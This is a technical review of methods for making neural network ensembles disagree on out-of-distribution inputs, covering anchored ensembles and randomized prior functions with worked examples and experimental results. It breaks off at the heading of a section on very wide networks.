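# Methods for making ensembles disagree away from the training data

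## How ensembles express uncertainty, and why their members agree too much

An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that are trained for the same task and whose predictions a user combines, usually by averaging. In deep learning the standard version is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. To build one, a user trains a single neural network architecture several times on the same data, each time independently and from different random starting weights, and averages the outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, rate this simple method the gold standard for estimating how unsure a network is, and it is the baseline for most newer methods.

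Averaging an ensemble's predictions tends to make them a little more accurate, but the spread between members is also useful. If several models fit the same data but answer a new question differently, the data presumably did not determine the answer. Practitioners therefore read the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcomes themselves, remains however much data one collects. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the chosen class of models and features.

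The spread of the members' predictions matters most on unfamiliar inputs. In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one, as when a network trained on scans from one hospital receives scans from another hospital's machine. Ideally, the members agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD inputs. Often they agree on OOD inputs too, and then they can all be wrong with no spread to indicate the error.

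Bayesian statistics gives a picture of what the spread ought to be. It starts from a prior, a distribution over models before the data are seen, and ends with a posterior, the distribution after. For a network with weights w and training examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on,

posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × …

and the ideal prediction averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Every factor after the prior concerns a training example. Far from those examples the data may constrain the function only weakly, and the posterior's predictions there spread roughly as widely as the prior allowed. A deep ensemble replaces this whole distribution with a handful of weight settings, each of which training has driven towards some peak of the posterior. Peaks are not random draws, and D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep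 Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that nothing in the recipe guarantees that the members sample from the right distribution.

### Two measures of disagreement

The way to measure disagreement depends on what the ensemble members output. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) gives the standard forms of the two usual measures.

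In regression, where the output is a number, disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions. With M members predicting μ₁ to μ_M and averaging to μ,

disagreement = (1/M) × Σ (μₘ − μ)².

Suppose four members predict 2.8, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.2. Their mean is 3.0, each lies 0.2 away from it, and the variance is 0.04. On an input less like the training data, the same four might predict 1, 2, 4 and 5. The mean is again 3.0, but the variance is 2.5. The user can see from the variance, but not from the mean, that the second prediction deserves less trust.

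In classification each member outputs a probability for every class. The simplest check is whether the members pick different labels. The finer measure is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

disagreement = H(mean prediction) − mean of H(each prediction).

Entropy, H, is low for a confident distribution and high for an even one; for two classes it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If one member gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9), each is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is the difference, 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both members had given (0.5, 0.5), the average would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero because their predictions would be identical.

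Mutual information is also zero when both members assign probability 0.99 to the same wrong class. Neither measure takes the true class into account, so their usefulness depends on whether the members disagree where the training data are consistent with more than one prediction.

### One training set, several rules

Training data often fit several rules that differ on new inputs, and a task is underspecified when its data do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models are underspecified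 to some extent.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built an image example for observing how a network chooses between rules. Each image stacks a small picture of a handwritten digit and a small photograph of a vehicle. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digit alone determines the class, and the vehicle alone very nearly does, since a standard image network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy.

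The researchers trained four well-known architectures on the stacked images, then shuffled one half at a time across the test set so that the shuffled half no longer carried any information about the class. The networks still scored 1, a perfect ranking, when the vehicles were shuffled, but all four dropped to about 0.5, equivalent to guessing, when the digits were shuffled. The networks had learned the digit, and their outputs showed no sign that they had learned anything about the vehicle.

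If the real task was to tell cars from trucks, the digit is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the new setting. Such a network will confidently classify an image of a zero stacked with a truck as a car, and so will every other member of an ensemble of such networks. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles of independently trained models on their data sets and found that they also relied exclusively on the simplest feature.

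Their further experiments, on synthetic data, suggest that a different random start would probably not have helped. They changed the initialisation scheme, scaled the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, and swapped the optimiser, but the networks learned the simple feature every time. When they started one network from weights that already classified perfectly using the harder features, further training made it use the simple feature as well. Even when the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and many complex ones were always right, the networks relied on the simple feature and had a 5% error rate. The same networks learned the complex features once the simple one was removed. For the stacked images, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports that a changed training procedure gets networks to extract information from the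 vehicle half, which neither scale nor plain ensembling had achieved.

Shah and colleagues designed these data sets to be stark, and independent members do not always make the same choice. D'Amour and colleagues found close to the opposite of Shah and colleagues' result in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Models that differed only in their random seed scored alike on ordinary test data but diverged on stress tests, and some had learned different shortcuts. A plausible explanation for both results is that chance decides between rules that are about equally easy to learn, whereas a rule that is much easier than the alternatives is learned from every starting point. If so, independent training is least informative when one shortcut is much easier to learn than any other rule.

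### Why independent training need not separate the members

Training lowers a loss computed on the training examples, so two functions that agree on those examples have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The loss therefore doesn't directly affect whether ensemble members agree away from the data. Their predictions there depend on the rest of the training procedure, nearly all of which they share, including the architecture, optimiser, learning rate and data. D'Angelo and Fortuin list three remaining sources of difference: the random initialisation, the noise from computing each update on a small batch of examples, and the number of different local optima that training might reach. If these don't make the members differ enough, any members added will duplicate existing ones.

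Ensemble members' trained weights differ, often by a lot, but members can be far apart in weight space, where they are compared by their parameters, and still be identical in function space, where they are compared by their outputs on chosen inputs. For example, swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so many distant points in weight space represent the same model.

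Vieira and colleagues found that ensembles of five graph neural networks barely disagreed across eight data sets. These networks make predictions about things like road networks and molecules by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. The classification ensembles assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct test labels than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% more in the classic image benchmarks. Most of the small gains came from better average predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. When the researchers deliberately shifted the inputs, errors grew, but the gain stayed below 3%. The members computed nearly the same function, yet they had not converged to similar weights, since averaging their weights into one network generally gave a worse model than a typical member.

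For predictions at the nodes of a graph they can partly explain why. When the members fit the labelled nodes exactly, the total variance between them, summed over all nodes, obeys

total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ.

Here ρ caps how much a member's predictions change, on average, between neighbouring nodes. E_min is the least change that fitting the labels requires, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. Mixing neighbours' features smooths the predictions, which tends to keep ρ low, and a low ρ leaves members little room to differ, even if they start from different random weights. The bound does not prove that ρ is always low in trained networks, and image networks have no such graph to smooth over. But it shows how an architecture shared by every member can nearly determine their predictions where there are no data.

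### The collapse of disagreement in larger models

Evidence suggests that larger networks disagree less, even though they have more ways to fit the same data. D'Angelo and Fortuin cite work in which the test error of an ensemble converged to that of a single network as the number of parameters grew. Their intuition is that training gets stuck at a point in weight space only if the loss curves upward in every direction, and such points become rarer as the number of directions grows. Larger networks are then less sensitive to their initial weights.

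Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests a different explanation. A large network may already behave like an average over many smaller models inside it. The members of an ensemble of large networks would then themselves be averages, which differ from each other much less than the models they average.

Suppose that the predictions of small models on some input have a variance of 0.04, and that each large member behaves like the average of n independent small models. The variance between large members is then 0.04/n, or 0.004 for n = 10. This exact n-fold fall depends on independence, and sub-models trained within one network are likely to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the variance would fall only to 0.022. Kirsch argues only that disagreement shrinks as the sub-ensembles grow and tends to zero.

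In classification, averaging models within each ensemble member can make their disagreement look like noise in the outcome. If half of the small models give one of the two predictions above, (0.9, 0.1), and the other half give (0.1, 0.9), their mutual information as separate members is 0.53 bits. Averaging them in large groups and treating each group as one member makes every member predict close to (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of the overall prediction is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is nearly zero. A user who reads mutual information as epistemic uncertainty would conclude that the uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, even though the small models make opposite predictions.

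Kirsch first tested explicit averaging. He grouped residual networks (a standard image architecture) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into sub-ensembles and treated each sub-ensemble as one member. As the sub-ensembles grew, the mutual information concentrated on smaller values and became worse at separating CIFAR-10 images from the OOD inputs, which were photographs of house numbers. The same collapse occurred with random forests, which average decision trees. This supports the averaging explanation because, at least for explicit averages, it rules out a cause specific to neural network training.

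He then looked for the effect in single networks of increasing size. Even among fairly small networks trained on handwritten digits, wider members disagreed less, and he reports a similar pattern in much larger vision models. Lower disagreement does not always harm detection, though. When pictures of clothing served as the OOD inputs for the digit networks, detection improved slightly with width although disagreement fell. This can happen because unfamiliar inputs can still rank above familiar ones if disagreement shrinks everywhere. But a fixed threshold stops working as networks widen, because a variance that would have been alarmingly high among small networks may never occur among large ones.

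That wide networks contain ensembles is still a hypothesis. To test it, Kirsch developed ways of splitting a large trained network into sub-models that differ from one another, and found that their disagreement recovered some of the lost signal. Sub-models from a wide network roughly matched an ensemble of separately trained networks of the same width, but did not return to the level of the narrow ones. So a single large network does hold usable variation, as the hypothesis predicts. The result does not exclude the older explanation that wide networks depend less on their starting weights, and the two could both be true.

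### Where a method can act

The disagreement described so far is natural, meaning that it arises from random initialisation and data order alone. Disagreement can also be induced by adding a term to the training procedure to produce it. Such a term can go in only a limited number of places.

One way to make ensemble members disagree is to act on their weights. Training normally erases much of the effect of a member's random initialization, but a penalty that pulls each member's weights toward its own random point can preserve some randomness. Another way is to add a fixed random function to each member's output. Training forces the member to cancel that function where there are data, but not elsewhere. Both methods can train members independently. A third method lets members interact during training, pushing them apart when their weights or outputs become too similar.

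The remaining option is to change the inputs. The stacked images never showed a zero with a truck, so training never penalized a member for learning only the digit. One can collect images of that kind, even without labels, and train the members to give different answers on them. They can do so only if at least one member learns to use something other than the digit.

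## Anchored ensembles, which tie each member to its own random weights

Most people who train neural networks add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that discourages needlessly jagged functions. In Bayesian terms, if the prior on a single network's weights is a normal distribution centred on zero, the weights that minimise the penalised loss are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable weights under the posterior. In an ensemble, however, the same penalty pulls every member towards the same point. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, explain that members trained with the penalty differ too little, while those trained without it overfit and may not reflect the prior at all.

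Anchored ensembling keeps the penalty on the weights but centres it on a different point for each member. This point, the member's anchor, is a random set of weights that is drawn once and then stays fixed. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the method. The user chooses a normal prior for the weights, then draws one anchor from it for each member. Each member starts training from separately drawn random weights and minimises its error on the data plus a penalty on its distance from its anchor. The user then combines the members' predictions as in any other ensemble. The 2018 version used each member's starting weights as its anchor, but the later experiments gave better results with the two separated.

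In regression, member j with weights w and anchor a minimises

loss = (1/N) × [ Σ (yₙ − prediction for xₙ)² + Σ γᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)² ],

where the first sum runs over the N training examples and the second over the weights. The strength of the penalty on weight i is

γᵢ = noise variance of the data / prior variance of weight i.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variance is 1. Moving a weight one unit from its anchor then adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.1 on one training example. With a noise variance of 1, it would add as much as an error of 1, because noisier examples are weaker evidence for moving the weight. A wider prior makes this penalty smaller. Each new example adds a term to the squared-error sum but not to the anchor penalty, so the anchor matters less as data accumulate. For classification, cross-entropy replaces the squared error, and γᵢ becomes 1 / (2 × prior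 variance).

### One weight, worked through

A model with a single weight illustrates what the anchors do. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the data alone give an estimate of 2, also with variance 1. Bayes' rule weights the two equally and gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.5.

A member with anchor a ends up halfway between its anchor and 2, the value the data favour, so its weight is 1 + a/2. An anchor of −1 gives a weight of 0.5, and an anchor of 1 gives 1.5. Since the anchors have variance 1, the trained weights have mean 1 and variance 0.25. The mean is correct, but the variance is half what it should be. Under ordinary weight decay, every anchor is effectively 0 and every member ends at 1. With no penalty, every member ends at 2. Neither ensemble has any spread. Pearce and colleagues cite a similar example, from Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis, as one of the criticisms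 that prompted their method.

Some weights may have no effect on the training error. In a network trained on handwritten digits, for example, some corner pixels may be black in every training image, so the weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero. Pearce and colleagues call these weights extrapolation parameters, because they can still affect predictions on new images. Only the penalty acts on such a weight, so training moves it all the way to its anchor. Its variance across the ensemble is therefore 1, the same as under the prior and the true posterior, since the data contain no information about it.

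If a corner pixel is zero in every training image, weight decay would shrink the weight attached to it to zero in every member, so a bright corner pixel in a new image would have no effect through that weight. Without a penalty, training would never move the weight from its starting value. Members of a plain ensemble therefore differ in such weights by an amount that depends on the initialisation, which people normally choose to make training go smoothly. With anchoring, the prior determines how much they differ.

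Between these two cases, if the data reduce a weight's variance to a fraction s of its prior variance, the anchored ensemble's variance is s times the true posterior variance. The ensemble is exact at s = 1. At s = 0.1, with a prior variance of 1, the true variance is 0.1 and the ensemble's is 0.01. The ensemble is too confident about weights that the data constrain. Tighter constraints make the error larger relative to the true variance, although the absolute error shrinks again once both variances are close to zero.

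### The general result

Adding randomness to a penalised loss and solving it many times is an older idea than anchored ensembling, and it has appeared under several names. *Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles* (2018) calls the family randomised MAP sampling. Pearce and colleagues analysed it for any number of weights, assuming that both the prior and the likelihood (how well each weight setting explains the data) are normal distributions over the weights. A covariance matrix, written Σ, then holds each weight's variance and how the weights vary together. The true posterior covariance is

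Σ_post = (Σ_prior⁻¹ + Σ_like⁻¹)⁻¹.

For the trained members to follow the true posterior exactly, the anchors need the prior's mean and the covariance

Σ_anchor = Σ_prior + Σ_prior Σ_like⁻¹ Σ_prior.

In the one-weight example this gives 1 + 1 = 2. Anchors with variance 2 would produce members with variance 0.5, as required. But the formula contains Σ_like, which describes how tightly the data constrain every combination of weights, and nobody can work that out in advance for a network of any size. The practical method drops the second term and draws the anchors from the prior itself. The members then have the correct mean and the covariance

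Σ_post Σ_prior⁻¹ Σ_post.

This shortcut generally understates the variances and overstates the correlations. In a three-weight example from the paper, the true posterior variances are 0.953, 0.589 and 0.638, while the shortcut gives 0.485, 0.215 and 0.220. The correlation between the first two weights rises from 0.317 to 0.585. The proof that correlations are overstated covers only two weights, though numerical examples suggest that the result holds for more.

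The shortcut is exact when the data either fix a combination of weights completely or don't constrain it at all. For example, two weights may affect the training predictions only through their sum. The data then determine the sum, so its variance is near zero with or without the shortcut, while the difference between the weights keeps its full prior spread. This can happen in a network when two hidden units both switch on in the gap between the same two data points. In a small numerical example of this kind, the shortcut gave variances of 0.166 and 0.338, against true values of 0.169 and 0.338. Pearce and colleagues argue that the method works better in practice than the general result would suggest because wide networks contain many such pairs of hidden units, along with many units that are inactive across the whole range of the data.

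### Assumptions that trained networks break

The assumption that the likelihood is normal holds exactly for linear regression, and for the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are fixed. It fails for a whole network, where the likelihood has many separate peaks and each member may settle at a different one. Pearce and colleagues still defend it. They believe many of the peaks are equivalent, as when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units. They also varied single weights in trained networks, with the rest fixed, and found curves that looked roughly normal. But curves for single weights near one solution are weak evidence about the joint shape over thousands of weights.

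The result for weights that the data do not constrain is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the likelihood elsewhere. But it covers only the variance of individual weights, and a prediction depends on all of them. For example, the signal from a bright corner pixel passes through later layers that the data do constrain, where the members may be too alike. Away from the data, the method is therefore exact for the unconstrained weights but only approximate for the predictions. The result also takes the prior's spread as given and does not show whether that spread is right.

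The theory also assumes that training reaches the MAP solution. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, the anchored networks trained for 25 passes through the data, the weight-decay networks for 30 and the unpenalised networks for 15. These numbers were chosen to give the networks roughly similar accuracy and confidence on the training data. A network stopped early may still depend on its starting weights, which do not appear in the formulas.

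Part of the original case for anchoring was that ordinary ensembles lack a Bayesian justification. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a deep ensemble is equivalent to a Bayesian neural network that learns an arbitrarily flexible prior from the data. This weakens the criticism of ordinary ensembles, but such a prior favours whichever weights best explain the training data, which doesn't by itself make the members disagree elsewhere. Anchoring sets the amount of disagreement away from the data in advance, through a prior that the user chooses.

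### Comparisons with exact inference

Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes as their width grows without limit. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose predictions can be computed exactly on small problems, so it can be used to check approximate methods. On six data points from a simple curve, Pearce and colleagues found that the predictions of ten anchored networks had a spread much like the exact one, including in the gaps between points. Two popular approximations, variational inference with independent weights and Monte Carlo dropout, understated the uncertainty in those gaps.

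In a numerical test, the researchers trained anchored ensembles on half of the Boston housing data and compared their predictions with a Gaussian process's on the other half. The predictions grew closer as the networks widened from 4 to 1,024 hidden units and the ensemble grew from 3 members to 40, though a small difference remained at the largest setting. The limiting Gaussian process keeps some spread at infinite width, so disagreement need not collapse as networks widen if the prior is suitably scaled, at least for networks with one hidden layer on in-distribution data.

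Delaunoy and Louppe (2022) made a harder comparison in *SAE*, while trying to reduce the computation that anchoring needs. Anchoring multiplies training computation by the number of members, as plain ensembling does, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that most users stop at about five members. Delaunoy and Louppe reasoned that networks trained towards nearby anchors should also be close to each other. Their sequential anchored ensembles therefore move the anchor in small random steps that eventually cover the prior, and train each new member briefly from the previous member's solution. With a budget of 10,000 passes through the data, the standard method trained 100 members, while the sequential method produced 4,510 in ten chains that each began with a full training run.

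They compared the standard and sequential anchored ensembles with a reference posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that requires a lot of computation and that researchers treat as the gold standard. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the standard ensemble chose the same top class as the reference on 86.2% of test images, and the sequential version did so on 90.3%. Increasing the standard ensemble from 10 members to 100 raised agreement only from 84.9% to 86.2%, so having too few members was probably not the main cause of the gap. For a smaller network, tested on a set in which four-fifths of the images were corrupted, the figures were 74.6% and 78.7%. Anchored ensembles of image networks are evidently much further from the exact posterior than the plots for six data points suggest.

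The sequential method was slightly worse on UCI-Gap, a set of regression tasks whose training data are missing a region. Delaunoy and Louppe were not certain why the results varied, but they suspect that some posteriors are hard to cross in small steps and that new random starts work better on them. The method took second and third place in two tracks of a 2021 competition on approximate Bayesian inference.

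### Regression benchmarks and noisy environments

Pearce and colleagues also tested anchored ensembles on UCI, a standard benchmark of ten regression data sets. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when predictions are accurate and their stated uncertainty fits the errors. Five anchored networks clearly beat the published deep-ensemble results on the three data sets with almost no noise, scoring 0.96 against 1.38 on Energy, −7.17 against −5.63 on Naval and 0.37 against 1.18 on Yacht. On the other seven, the differences were smaller and mostly in favour of deep ensembles, whose members also estimated how noisy each outcome was.

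These scores are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. The benchmark may also measure uncertainty poorly. Pearce and colleagues questioned it themselves because a single network with one fixed error bar for every input scored 0.57 on Energy, better than either ensemble. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, adds that log-likelihood measures how well the uncertainty matches the variation in the outcomes, not whether it rises where data are scarce.

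Experiments in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, gave mixed results. In the 2018 paper, anchoring did no better than a plain ensemble at learning to balance a pole on a cart, and Pearce and colleagues suggested that protection from overfitting may be no advantage in an environment without noise. In the 2020 paper, which added noise to a related task, anchored ensembles lost the least performance and ensembles trained without a penalty came second. Anchoring helped most with high noise in this task but with low noise in the regression benchmark. These results are slightly at odds, though the benchmark scored predictions and the control task scored how well the program performed.

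### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The experiments most relevant to induced disagreement measured how often an ensemble was at least 90% confident about inputs from outside its training data. In one, Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on eight of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and held out sneakers and trousers. The table gives the share of predictions with at least 90% confidence, averaged over five runs.

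| Inputs | No penalty | Weight decay | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.733 | 0.634 | 0.631 |
| Held-out clothing classes | 0.581 | 0.429 | 0.452 |
| Distorted clothing | 0.364 | 0.342 | 0.246 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Random noise | 0.045 | 0.143 | 0.006 |

On random noise, anchoring cut the share of confident predictions from 14.3% under weight decay to 0.6%. It brought no measurable gain over weight decay on the held-out clothing, the unfamiliar inputs that most resembled the training data. The share of confident predictions with anchoring was slightly lower for sneakers (57.8% against 58.9%) and higher for trousers (32.5% against 26.9%), but the standard errors were 2 to 5 percentage points, so these differences don't establish that anchoring made things worse.

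The theory offers a plausible explanation. Random noise lights up pixels that were dark in most training images, so it brings in weights that the data barely affected and that anchoring keeps different across members. A sneaker occupies much the same pixels as other shoes, so it uses weights that the data have already made similar across members. The results for distorted images are consistent with this explanation. For images with inverted brightness, which turns a dark background bright, the share fell from 0.213 under weight decay to 0.025 under anchoring, but for rotated images it fell only from 0.556 to 0.497.

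An experiment on film reviews showed the same pattern. Ensembles trained to classify reviews as positive or negative were tested on strings of words drawn from the 100 rarest in their vocabulary, whose weights were seldom updated during training. Weight-decay ensembles were highly confident on 5.5% of these strings, and anchored ensembles on 0.9%. On ordinary news articles the two were nearly equal, at 5.1% and 4.9%.

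The share of confident predictions measures disagreement only indirectly, because the average can also fall below 90% when all the members make the same low-confidence prediction. But five members can average at least 90% on one class only if each gives it at least 50%, since the other four can give it at most 100%. So on roughly 45% of the held-out clothing images, all five anchored members favoured the same wrong class, because the correct class was not among the classes they could predict.

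Anchored ensembles would probably have the same trouble with the images that Shah and colleagues built by stacking digits and vehicles. An image of a zero above a truck contains no pixels that were always dark in training, and the anchored loss doesn't reward a member for using the vehicle. Every member could still rely on the digit unless an anchor happened to make the vehicle much easier to learn.

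### Recent uses

Anchoring is still used, sometimes in a form that departs from the theory. *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon* (2026), an analysis of particle-scattering data, uses it because ordinary weight decay underestimates the uncertainty in regions without measurements. Its penalty is the average squared distance between each weight and its anchor, multiplied by an adjustable strength. The covariance formulas apply only if this strength matches the ratio of noise variance to prior variance, but weights that the data don't constrain end at their anchors either way.

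*An uncertainty-aware physics-informed neural network solution for the Black-Scholes equation* (2025) uses an anchored penalty in a network that prices financial options, and allows the anchor to come from a first stage of training instead of the prior. This would change the meaning of the spread in an ensemble, because a weight that the data don't affect returns to its anchor, and members that shared a single first-stage anchor would have the same value for that weight.

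## Randomized prior functions, which add a fixed random network to each member

Anchoring influences an ensemble's disagreement through the members' weights, but users care about the members' outputs. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, acted on the outputs directly. They gave each member a second network with random weights that training never changes, and added the two networks' outputs to get the member's prediction. The frozen network is the member's prior function.

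The motivation came from reinforcement learning, where an agent (the learning program) collects its own data. If it has only ever received a reward of zero, an ensemble trained on those rewards may predict zero everywhere, even for states the agent has never visited, and the agent then has no reason to visit them. The paper illustrates this with eleven evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, where the target is 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. A plain ensemble fitted the points exactly and had almost no spread anywhere. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on its own random resample of the data, gave a wide spread to the right of the last point but almost none to the left, because resampling zeros only produces more zeros.

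### How to train a member

The user builds each member in five steps:

1. Perturb the training data, either by adding random noise to the targets or by bootstrapping.
2. Draw a prior function p, usually a network with random weights, and freeze it.
3. Initialise a second network, f, in the ordinary way.
4. Train f so that f(x) + p(x) fits the perturbed targets.
5. Predict f(x) + p(x) on new inputs.

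At a training input x with target y, the trainable network f has to learn y − p(x), where p is the fixed random network. If the target is 3 and two members have prior values of −1 and 2, their trainable networks learn 4 and 1, and both members predict 3. On an input far from the data, training doesn't force f to cancel p, so the members will usually disagree. They can still agree if the correction f learned on the data also works at the new input.

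### A case in which the method is exact

For linear models, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with variance λ, and the outcomes have normal noise with variance σ². For each member, draw weights v from the prior and add fresh noise with variance σ² to every target, giving ỹₙ. Then find the weights u that minimise

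Σ (ỹₙ − (v + u)·xₙ)² + (σ²/λ) × ‖u‖².

The member's total weights, w = v + u, are an exact posterior sample. The loss penalizes the distance between w and v, so it is the anchored loss with noisy targets. The noise adds the variance that ordinary anchored ensembles lack.

In a two-state example, the model has separate weights for states A and B. The prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the only observation is a value of 2 at A. The numbers for A match the one-weight anchoring example, so its posterior again has mean 1 and variance 0.5, while B keeps its prior variance of 1.

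One member might draw prior values of −1 for A and 1.3 for B, and a noisy target of 2.4. At A, the trainable part u minimises (2.4 + 1 − u)² + u², which gives u = 1.7 and a prediction of 0.7. In general, the prediction at A is the average of the noisy target and the prior value. Both have variance 1, so their average has variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires. Without noise in the targets, the variance is only 0.25, as it was with anchoring.

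At B, only the penalty applies, so the trainable part stays at zero and the member predicts its prior value of 1.3. The variance across the ensemble at B is 1, which is again correct. Members that start at zero and have no prior functions would all predict 0 at B, even with perturbed targets.

This result requires the penalty, because without it each member would reproduce its noisy target exactly, and the variance at A would be 1. The general algorithm for deep networks doesn't include an explicit penalty, and a deep network isn't linear in its weights, so Osband and colleagues present the lemma only as a sanity check.

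### The scale of the prior function

The user multiplies the random network by a number, usually written β, to set the size of the prior function. In the two-state model, choosing β is equivalent to choosing the prior variance. The table gives the resulting variance between members, with the noise variance still at 1.

| Prior variance | Variance at A (observed once) | Variance at B (never observed) |
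|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 |

With a very small prior, the members barely disagree anywhere, so their spread is nearly the same at the observed and unobserved states. A large prior makes the difference clear, but the variance of 100 at B comes entirely from the user's choice of prior. A later section discusses whether such a spread matches the real error.

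A large prior function also takes longer to cancel. When Osband and colleagues varied β on a control task, agents with a small β soon settled on doing nothing and earned no reward. Agents with a large β took longer to learn, though the researchers expected them to succeed eventually.

The scale would also matter for the images that Shah and colleagues built by stacking digits and vehicles. Suppose the targets are −1 for a zero with a car and 1 for a one with a truck, and that each prior function adds a random value for the digit to a random value for the vehicle, where each value has variance 1. Even if f uses only the digit, it has to cancel both random values on the training images, so it subtracts the zero's value and the car's value for any image with a zero. For a zero stacked with a truck, the member then predicts −1, plus the truck's random value, minus the car's.

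This prediction has mean −1 and variance 2 across members, so about 24% of members would give a positive number, the class for trucks. If the prior functions were a tenth as large, the variance would be 0.02 and practically every member would give the same wrong answer. So prior functions can flag an image that anchoring would probably miss. But the members that answer "truck" do so by chance, because none has learned that the vehicle predicts the class.

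### Exploration experiments

Osband and colleagues ran their main experiment on an artificial grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls. It has two actions, and which one moves it right varies from cell to cell. Each move to the right subtracts 0.01/N from the total reward, and only reaching the far right adds to it, by 1. The agent therefore has to move right at every step to finish with a positive total, and there are 2^N possible sequences of actions. An agent that explores by taking occasional random actions needs at least on the order of 2^N episodes.

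Each of 20 members estimated the total future reward of every action. At the start of an episode, the agent picked a member at random and followed its estimates until the episode ended. If that member's prior function gave a high value to a distant cell, the agent would head there over many steps, even if it lost reward on the way. A method that chose a new random action at every step would rarely get so far.

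The researchers compared three kinds of bootstrapped ensemble on grids of up to N = 60: one without a prior, one that pulled each member's weights towards their random starting values, and one with prior functions. All three did much better than random exploration, but only the ensemble with prior functions kept learning as the grid grew. Its learning time rose roughly as N³, so doubling N from 30 to 60 makes learning take about 8 times as long. Under 2^N growth, it would take about a billion times as long. Pulling the weights towards random values helped little, however strong the pull.

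Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights does little to control the much smaller set of outputs. Starting weights also affect how well training works, so using them as the prior makes them serve two purposes. The comparison tied each member to its own starting weights rather than to a separately drawn anchor, so it doesn't rule out a better version of anchoring.

Two further tasks required the agent to generalise between states. In one, a pole hung from a cart, and the agent received a reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and centred. Moving the cart reduced the reward. The ensemble with prior functions learned to balance the pole, while a bootstrapped ensemble without them, a standard deep Q-network and a leading continuous-control method never achieved a positive total reward. The other task was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which hundreds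 of steps can separate one reward from the next. The ensemble members shared image-processing layers to save computation, and the experiment covered several prior scales, with three runs each. The prior functions again made a large difference to how well the agent explored.

These results show that the members varied usefully, but not that their spread was calibrated to their errors. Exploration only requires some member to overestimate the value of a new state enough for the agent to try it. Osband and colleagues note that a random prior function is exponentially unlikely to describe a good policy, and doesn't need to. An ensemble whose spread was several times the true error could explore just as successfully.

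Prior functions can also interfere with learning, because an agent of this kind trains partly on its own estimates. The target for the value of a state is the reward r plus the estimated value of the next state, reduced by a discount factor γ. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show that the trainable network then learns as if the reward were

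r + γ p(next state) − p(current state).

If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the prior values are 3 at the next state and −2 at the current one, the apparent reward is 4.7. A perfect learner would still arrive at the right sum of the prior and trained outputs, but in practice the differences between prior values act as noise that carries into later estimates. One remedy splits the trainable part into three networks. The first learns ordinary rewards, the second cancels the prior function on visited states, and the third carries uncertainty back from later states. On a cart-and-pole task, this improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error.

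### Very wide networks

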